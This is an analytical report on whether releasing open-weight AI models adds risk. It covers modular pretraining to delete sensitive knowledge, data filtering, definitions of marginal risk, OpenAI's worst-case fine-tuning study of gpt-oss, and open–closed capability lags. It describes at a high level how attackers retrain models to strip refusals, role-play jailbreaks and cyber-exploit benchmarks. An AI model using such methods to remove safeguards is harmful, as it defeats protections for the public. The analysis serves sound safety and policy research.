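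Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get a model with sensitive knowledge and one without it from a single training run. The work comes from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. The method adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module leaves a model much like one that never saw the text. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the module from the published file, because anyone could turn it back on if it were only switched off.

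Their main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They measured the results with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to predict a subject's text as well as the modified model does) ÷ (the ordinary model's full training)

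A ratio of 1 means the modified model is as good as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means it is as good as that model was halfway through training. After a module was deleted, the model did about as well in general use as one trained on filtered data, and about as badly on the missing subject. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, for example, the model scored 0.99 on a topic it kept and 0.61 on a deleted one, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without that topic.

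Modules did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. The researchers left half of the training data unlabelled, so the filter missed a lot of sensitive text. The ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for the filtered one. Tolerating missing labels is useful because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

Roland and colleagues tested hostile retraining only mildly. They allowed the attacker about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability. Their models had up to 5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Nobody knows whether the separation would survive that training. At publication, Anthropic had not applied the method to its production models.

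They also found that removal works better in larger models, as the studies of filtering found for filtering. But the improvement is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues say the larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they are supposed to lack. The absolute level is what matters to an attacker, and a very large model with its virology module deleted might still be better at virology than a small model with nothing removed.

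### Why biology is easier to leave out than cyber

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings and laboratory techniques that most people never need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on such knowledge because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. Filtering does not work well on general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

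Removing dangerous knowledge also makes the model less useful to biologists, because knowledge that helps people make vaccines overlaps with knowledge that helps them make weapons. The filter may also need to be broad, because the work that Casper and colleagues survey suggests that removing an entire field gives durable protection but removing a narrow scientific topic does not.

In cyber, the dangerous ability is mostly a skill, close to that of repairing software. A model trained on large amounts of code, bug reports and repairs can learn much of it without reading anything about hacking. Removing all of that material would ruin it as a coding model, and removing only the texts on attacks might leave it able to work out the attacks itself. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines warns more generally that a capable model may re-derive dangerous knowledge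 that its developer filtered out.

The modular experiment included cybersecurity, but it is weak evidence on this point. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the general training data. After deleting the module, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. They did not test whether it could find or exploit a software flaw, and models of that size could probably do little of either. They acknowledge that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a desired one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

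Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, is more hopeful. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, he calls it "plausibly difficult" to filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering, but says he once thought the same about biology. Until someone tries such filtering on a strong coding model, it is safer to assume that an open model good enough to attract programmers will keep most of its cyber ability once its safeguards are removed.

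### What would make premise 3 false, and who has shown it

Let A(m, b) be the greatest dangerous capability in one domain that an attacker with budget b can get out of model m. The budget has to cover data and expertise as well as computing. For a release that leads the open field in general ability, premise 3 fails in that domain if

A(new, b) ≤ A(old, b)

for every budget that attackers plausibly have, where "old" is whichever existing open model gives them most. The new model would then be better for ordinary users and no better for attackers.

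To show this, a developer would have to retrain both models as hard as a serious attacker would, with expertise and good data, and let the models use search tools. Outside testers would need to repeat the work, because other attackers might succeed where the first team failed. Comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would show whether the filtering made the difference.

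No developer has published such a result for a competitive general-purpose model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* have about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3 and were weaker than other open models of their size. Several large developers say they filter hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had removed or how they had checked the effect. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found the filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

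Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling more thoroughly than most developers do. Before releasing it in 2026, the company retrained the model to find its worst-case capabilities and had four outside organisations test it. But it defended the release by arguing that Inkling added little risk beyond existing open models. It did not claim to have removed a dangerous capability, and it calls such removal an open research question. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic named modular training as a possible way to make them safer and said that testing should settle whether developers can reduce the risk.

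Specialised biology models provide the closest real-world test of what remains after safeguards are removed. The developers of two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out many viral sequences from the training data before publishing the weights, and ESM3-open is much worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins as a result. Maiwald and colleagues report that further training has since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the protection this training undid.

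## Counterfactual availability and marginal risk

Thinking Machines published Inkling after concluding that the model added little to the risk from open-weight models people could already download. This argument is the usual way to deny premise 4, which says that the capability would not otherwise have been free to download so soon. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody. How strong the argument is depends on what counts as "elsewhere", and its defenders have meant different things by it.

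### Definitions of marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to existing risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They thought earlier warnings had skipped this comparison. For example, a study showing that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen is weak evidence of added risk if the same information is on the internet.

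Kapoor and colleagues propose a framework with six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could improve its defences, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that these six could not show an increase in risk by themselves, but did not say they were wrong.

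"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examines the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It rates the risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It rates the risk as considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, and anyone could then use the adapted models without much skill. The existence of an older way to do the same harm therefore doesn't show that the marginal risk is low, since the new tool may make the harm much easier.

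The conclusion about software flaws is from February 2024 and is now out of date. Thinking Machines cites an April 2026 report in which Anthropic said its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of new security flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks by itself. An open model with that ability would add far more to what older tools can do than the open models of 2024 did.

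The US government took up the idea a few months after Kapoor and colleagues. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk has to be greater than the risk from comparable closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models, and come from future open models "over and above" those already released.

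The third condition matters most for the objection, and it is easy to leave out. Meta, for example, advised NTIA to compare open models with closed models and older technologies, but the passage NTIA quotes from Meta's comment does not mention existing open models.

NTIA also says its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. It compared open models with other systems to avoid setting stricter rules for open models than for systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The evidence available in 2024 was not enough for the agency to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It noted that most research examines models after their release, so evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive too late.

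The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases societal risk" beyond that from existing models or other technologies. The important word is "counterfactually". It calls for a comparison between the world with the release and the world without it:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

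Nobody can observe the world both with and without a release, so anyone estimating marginal risk has to choose a baseline to stand in for the world without it.

### Four baselines

The lowest baseline is tools that don't use AI, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software. It was a natural choice when models mostly repeated what people could look up. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. This baseline has little to do with premise 4 for current models, because an attacker without the new model can still use an older one.

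A second baseline is the best closed model, with its safeguards. The public uses closed models under supervision, so an open release can add risk by allowing unsupervised use, even though closed models are ahead of open ones. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

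Safeguards on closed models also fail, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. This baseline should be the level of capability an attacker can get from the closed model despite its safeguards, which is somewhere between none and the model's full capability. Nobody knows this level precisely, and it changes whenever a developer improves monitoring or someone finds a new jailbreak.

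A third baseline is the open frontier, meaning the best open-weight model already available in the domain of interest, measured after an attacker has removed its safeguards. This baseline gives the clearest test because testers can download the rival models and retrain them.

The last baseline is the open-weight model that people expect a rival to publish within months. Using it requires a forecast, and it changes the question from whether the release adds capability to how long it will be before a rival's model matches it.

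An example with invented scores shows how much depends on the choice. A developer plans to release a safe open model that scores 110 on a test of cyber attack skills once someone removes its refusals. The best existing open model scores 100. The best closed model scores 130, but an attacker who has to get around its safeguards can reach only 90 with it. Developers expect a rival to publish an open model that scores 110 in four months.

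| Baseline | What an attacker can get without the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools without AI | 20 | 90 points |
| Best closed model, ignoring its safeguards | 130 | Nothing |
| Best closed model, counting its safeguards | 90 | 20 points |
| Best open model today | 100 | 10 points |
| Open model expected in four months | 100 now, 110 later | 10 points for four months |

The same release looks reckless in the first row and harmless in the second, so a developer who wants to publish it and an opponent can each find a row that supports their position.

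The choice isn't arbitrary, though, because an attacker will use the best option available. Let A(m, b) again be the greatest dangerous capability that an attacker with budget b can get out of model m. Let B(t, b) be the most that the same attacker could get at date t from everything else, whether open models, closed models or ordinary tools. Then

capability added at date t = A(new, b) − B(t, b), or zero if that is negative

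In the example, B is 100, the largest of 20, 90 and 100, until the rival's release raises it to 110. The new model therefore adds 10 points for four months. NTIA's three conditions apply the same logic to the present, since a risk counts only if it exceeds all three comparisons.

Risk depends on more than capability. Two models with equal scores can pose different risks if one is easier to run or works in more languages, and better defences can reduce the harm from either. But if a release adds no capability for any plausible attacker, most of the case against it no longer holds.

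In practice, the closed frontier often gets more weight than this reasoning justifies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. Most competitive safe open models would fall below that threshold because, like the model in the example, they would beat every open rival but trail the best closed model. If the safeguards on closed models work reasonably well, such a release can still add a lot to the capabilities available to attackers.

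### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most detailed public attempt to measure marginal risk in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Developers had usually tested the safety of their open models by reporting how often the models refused harmful requests, but a determined attacker would retrain the model first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become after such retraining, and whether this would advance the frontier in biology or cybersecurity.

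They acted as the attacker, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0% and it kept its general ability, as premise 3 predicts. Then they trained it further to be as capable as possible in each domain and gave it tools such as a web browser.

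Most of the biology tests covered harmless work that requires the same skills as dangerous work. One tested tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. In two others, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. One of these two used procedures that are not available online, which experts with doctorates had written up from their own work. A fourth test used long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technology, ran four more tests.

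The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with one closed model, a version of OpenAI's o3 trained not to refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its own risk framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
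|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Mistakes in published procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long questions on biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | Clearly better | Worse |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing | About level |

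Testing only the released version of a model is not enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer, but after retraining it exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in procedures. OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology-related data in pretraining, but the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

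To test cyber capabilities, the researchers used hacking competition problems, from high school to professional level, and five simulated computer networks that the model had to break into step by step. Extra training raised the score on professional problems only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The models usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time poorly and giving up too soon on a promising approach. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so removing its refusals would not have helped the attacker.

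Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

Across the biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model. If the open frontier is the highest capability of any open model, these scores show a small advance in biology, and premise 2 is true of gpt-oss to that extent. The word "significantly" allows for such an advance, which OpenAI defended as too small to matter.

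Even that small advance may not be real. The researchers did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. An attacker who put the same effort into Kimi K2 might have matched gpt-oss. This weakness exaggerates the advance, so it does not undermine the decision to publish. On most tests, at least one of the other open models scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without browsing, or better.

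Other weaknesses count against the conclusion. The researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also treated test scores as the only difference between models, although one model may be easier to run or retrain than another. Their closed baseline, a version of o3 that never refuses, is also generous. They describe it as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, so a real attacker would probably get less.

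The cyber tests leave a larger gap in the evidence because they compared gpt-oss only with o3. They cannot show whether it was the most capable open model in cyber. They do show that its cyber ability was low in absolute terms, which was reassuring enough in August 2025. That would not be enough for a current model, because developers have reported far stronger cyber abilities in 2026.

Transformer criticised the approach for relying on a baseline that keeps changing and on OpenAI's internal framework, with no outside oversight. It pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with similar open models and no comparable evaluations. Such releases make the next developer's baseline depend partly on models whose worst-case capabilities nobody has published.

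### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is a clearer case of a model below the open frontier. The company said at launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares it with five other open-weight models, including GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inkling lost to at least one of them on every test of reasoning, coding, factual accuracy and vision. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. But Inkling scored highest among these open models on a test of resistance to adversarial requests, with 78% compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It therefore corresponds to the safer model that scores 95 in the earlier example.

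The company's internal tests had three parts. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber, and tested both the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful actions with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in text, images and audio and in 17 languages. In all three, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small performed similarly to other open-weight models.

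Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. From these tests and a worst-case tuning study like OpenAI's, the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility would make harmful capability meaningfully easier to use. These questions address a gap that Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged in their own study. Customisation is a practical concern for Inkling because the company sells a service for fine-tuning it. The model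 card lists no scores for other open-weight models on its audio tests, so readers cannot tell from it whether Inkling trails or leads the open field in audio.

The assessment is harder to check than OpenAI's because the model card gives detailed scores for general ability but only a conclusion about weapons and cyber. The card also applies the comparison to Inkling's safeguards. Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that testers presented as role-play or phrased indirectly, and the card describes this as behavior to expect from any open-weight model. That may be true, but if every developer measures its safeguards against the current norm, none has a reason to improve it, even though better safeguards were the purpose of releasing a safe model.

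### Two precedents

In 2019 OpenAI was deciding how to release GPT-2, a language model with the then-new ability to write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to write phishing emails. According to its comment to NTIA, it published a small version first and larger ones over time, so that people could study the effects of each stage. It published the full model after seeing no significant misuse. Staged release divides the assessment of marginal risk into smaller steps, because each version only has to be compared with the slightly weaker one already public.

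People often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm because the feared wave of misuse did not appear. Even so, OpenAI released GPT-3, a much more capable model, only through its own service in 2020, partly because it could not predict how people would use the model and wanted to be able to adjust access. One early model did little visible harm, but that does not show the same is true of models that find software vulnerabilities by themselves.

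EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group trying to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, used the reply more directly. In a June 2021 essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, Connor Leahy argued that OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible and that well-funded groups could build their own. He added that safety researchers outside the large companies needed access to one. EleutherAI released the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that month and a 20-billion-parameter model in 2022, but it never released a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

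Leahy was right that others would build such models. In July 2022, BigScience, an international research collaboration, published a model about the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI's models became standard tools for researchers, but they also reached criminals. In 2023, sellers on hacking forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails, which was reportedly built on EleutherAI's GPT-J.

GPT-J was weaker than GPT-3, but it was among the strongest language models anyone could download at the time. EleutherAI was therefore defending a release at or beyond the open frontier, and it did so by citing a closed model and the models that others would soon build. Its defence would have been much weaker if it had compared GPT-J with the open models of 2021.

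### Matching the open frontier and exceeding it

Of the four baselines, existing open models support the reply most strongly. If a new model is no more capable than the best open one in any dangerous domain, for attackers with any plausible budget, then releasing it doesn't make any dangerous capability available sooner. Premises 2 and 4 then fail, and so does the objection. Inkling seems to be close to this case. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss exceeded the frontier by too little to matter much.

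But the objection concerns releases that exceed the open frontier by enough to win users. The Manhattan Institute and the Hindustan Times op-ed both call for such a release. If a model clearly beats all existing open models in a dangerous domain, its developer cannot defend it by saying that those models already offer the same capability. This version of the reply is therefore weakest for the most competitive releases.

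For the same reason, the assessments of gpt-oss and Inkling are poor precedents for releasing a model that leads the open frontier. They show how a developer can test for marginal risk, but the same tests could easily produce the opposite result for a stronger model. A developer that wants to lead would then have to withhold the model or justify its release on other grounds.

One argument is that the model outperforms existing open models only in harmless domains, so comparing it with them still supports the release in dangerous domains. Keeping a model from leading in a dangerous domain is easier for biology than for cyber.

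Another argument is that closed models already provide the capability. Its strength depends on how well those models' safeguards work. This is awkward for safety-minded developers, many of whom also run closed services and spend heavily on monitoring them. The better that monitoring works, the less an attacker can get from the closed models, and the more an equally capable open release would add.

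The reply also has a limit even for a model that only matches the open frontier, because marginal risk doesn't measure how much risk already exists. If the best open model were already above the danger threshold, a second one just like it would add little risk, but the total risk would still be too high. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well, partly because small additions can build up over many releases.

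If a model is ahead in a dangerous domain, the only defence left is the fourth baseline. The developer can concede that the release adds capability today but argue that a rival would have published the same thing soon afterwards. In the invented example, this argument reduces a permanent gain of 10 points to one that lasts four months. The argument would be much weaker if the rival needed two years, or if it could move quickly only by learning from the safe model.

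## How soon a rival open model would have appeared

A developer whose safe model would be the most capable open model can still deny premise 4 by arguing that a competitor would soon have released an equally capable one. The rival in the invented example took four months, but real competitors have usually matched the leading open model's general ability sooner. There is much less evidence about dangerous abilities, such as developing cyber attacks, and that evidence depends heavily on two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

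### Catching up with closed models and catching up with the open leader

The argument depends on how long it takes another developer's open model to match the current open leader. Researchers most often publish a different figure, the open–closed lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Suppose a closed model scores 100 in January and company A publishes an open model with the same score in May. The open–closed lag is four months. If company B publishes an equivalent open model in June, withholding A's model would have made the public wait only one more month. If B instead needs until the following May, the lag is still four months, but A's release has brought the capability forward by a year.

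The time open developers usually take to catch up with closed models is a direct guide only when the developer of the leading closed model publishes that model's weights. No open rival is close, so the public would otherwise wait about that long, minus the time the model has already been on sale. If the usual lag is four months, publishing on launch day brings the capability forward by about four months, and publishing three months after launch brings it forward by about one.

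### The open leaders since May 2025

For models released up to April 2026, the table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many test results into one score. Epoch's scores for this period stop in May, so the next three models have scores from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the last has one from the firm's Progress Index. Scores on different indexes are not comparable. A model's lead starts when its weights become public, even if customers could already use it through a service.

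| Model | Developer | Weights public | Score | Weeks in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 (Epoch) | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July version) | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 (Epoch) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 (Epoch) | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 (Epoch) | 10 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 (Epoch) | 2 |
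| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 (Epoch) | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 53 (Intelligence Index) | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July 2026 (planned date) | 60 (Intelligence Index) | About 5 alone, then up to 10 level with GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Late August 2026 (planned date) | 60 (Intelligence Index) | Up to 10, level with Kimi K3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 337 (Progress Index) | 4 by 3 December, and still leading |

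Some of these changes of leader may not be real. Epoch's error range for Qwen3 is 142 to 153, wider than the whole rise from the first row to the sixth. Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, scored 0.2 points below Qwen3, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Counting it as the leader would cut Qwen3's time in the lead from 18 weeks to 15. Epoch's entry for GLM-5.1 doesn't record whether the weights were public, and if they were not, Kimi K2.5 led for 12 weeks. The figures in the last column are upper limits, because a model missing from these scores could have led for part of the time.

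The argument depends on a rival matching the leading model, so a company's improvements on its own model don't support it. Another company took 8 weeks to match the May version of DeepSeek-R1, 18 for Qwen3, 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 10 for Kimi K2.5, 2 for GLM-5.1, 8 for Kimi K2.6, 6 for GLM-5.2 and about 5 for Kimi K3. The median is eight weeks and the longest is about four months. Kimi K2.6 may have been matched about a week after its release, since Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro level with it at the end of April. No rival had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro as of 3 December.

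*How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis based on the Intelligence Index, finds that only 23 of 324 open models scored higher than every open model before them.

### Estimates of the open–closed lag

Using data to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by model. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score.

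*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

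Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag vary with the tests used. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it matched GPT-5.4 and was 3.4 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall capability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. CAISI estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are, and some of its tests are private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on CAISI's private software engineering test it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so lags measured only on public tests may be underestimates.

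CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same result on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the longer simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

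Mozilla estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing the length of the tasks each can complete, using METR's data on how long those tasks take skilled people. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that length was doubling every 5.5 months, which implies a lag of 4.4 months. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report put open models 2 to 5 months behind at a tenth of the cost, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news tracker *Open source*.

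Most of these estimates fall between two and six months for general ability. They measure how long ago closed models passed the score that open models have now. They do not measure how long open models will take to reach today's best closed score, which depends on how fast open developers improve from here. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI likewise says its figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

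### Estimating the advance

A rough estimate of a release's advance needs only two numbers, the size of its lead and the speed of the open field:

advance in months = 12 × (points above the best open model) ÷ (points the open frontier gains a year)

If a safe model scores 3.5 points above the best open model and the open frontier gains 14 points a year, releasing the model advances the frontier by 3 months (12 × 3.5 ÷ 14). The yearly gain should be what other developers would achieve if the safe model's developer published nothing.

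The open frontier's speed is hard to estimate because the result depends on which model the measurement starts from. Between the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.6, the frontier rose 9.4 points on Epoch's index in just under eleven months, or 10.5 points a year. At that speed, a 3.5-point lead lasts 4 months. Starting two months later, with Qwen3, lowers the speed to 7.9 points a year, and the same lead lasts more than 5 months. Starting with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December raises it to 13.4 points a year, and the lead lasts about 3 months.

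The lead is also uncertain. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the true lead over it might be much larger than the measured 3.5 points, or there might be no lead.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, while the open frontier rises in steps. A safe model halfway between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in ability would have led for almost six weeks if published on 17 June, the day after GLM-5.2, but for only one day if published on 26 July. The formula gives the same advance in both cases because it doesn't include how long the current leader has been out or how close the next one is. A developer usually knows when the current leader was released but can only guess when the next one will be.

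Rivals have typically matched the leader in eight weeks, less than the 3 months in the example, partly because new leaders have usually been only slightly ahead. On Epoch's index, four of the five changes of leader up to April 2026 raised the frontier by less than 2 points, and the other raised it by 3.6. At 14 points a year, a lead of 1.7 points should last about six weeks, which is close to the observed times. A developer that wants to win users from an established rival may need a bigger lead, which should last longer. However, even a big lead may not last long, since Kimi K3 was 7 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index and Z.ai still planned to publish the weights of an equal model about a month later.

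### Would the rival have come as quickly without the release?

All these waiting times come from cases where the leader published its model. They measure the advance correctly only if rivals would have kept the same timetable without that release. If company B took two months to match A's model but would have taken five without it, the true advance is five months, and an estimate based on the release dates would be three months too low.

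Releasing a safe open model can make rival models appear sooner. Other developers can reuse the published model in their own work, and a company that has just lost the lead has a commercial reason to hurry its next model or to publish weights it had meant to keep private. Withholding the safe model would remove that pressure. A release could also delay rival open models, if a company decides its model is not worth publishing once it no longer leads.

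GLM-5.3 is fairly good evidence that a rival open model can be developed independently. Z.ai announced it within three weeks of the planned release date for Kimi K3's weights, which left little time to learn from them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai built it entirely by further training its own GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. Z.ai would probably have produced a similar model without Kimi K3. But Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available as a service on 16 July, so Z.ai had a month to respond and could have brought its launch forward.

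Further training of an existing model also explains why rivals can match each other so quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's November leader as Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training. A company with a strong base model can evidently gain several points in two or three months without training a new one from scratch. A company without one would take longer, so not every company that publishes open models is a potential rival.

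The longer waits are harder to interpret. In 2025, it took more than three months for anyone outside Alibaba to clearly match Qwen3. Rivals may have used its published weights and still needed that long, in which case the advance was larger than the release dates suggest. Or they may have been working on their own models all along.

### Near-parity overall and a wide gap in exploit development

The argument has to hold in each dangerous domain separately, and general scores are a poor guide to whether it does. At launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked almost level with the best closed models, scoring within a few points of them on the Intelligence Index. The British and American AI institutes then tested it together on cyber tasks and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

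They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to attack a system. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

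| Result | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | Not given |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 for the best models | 1 | Not given |

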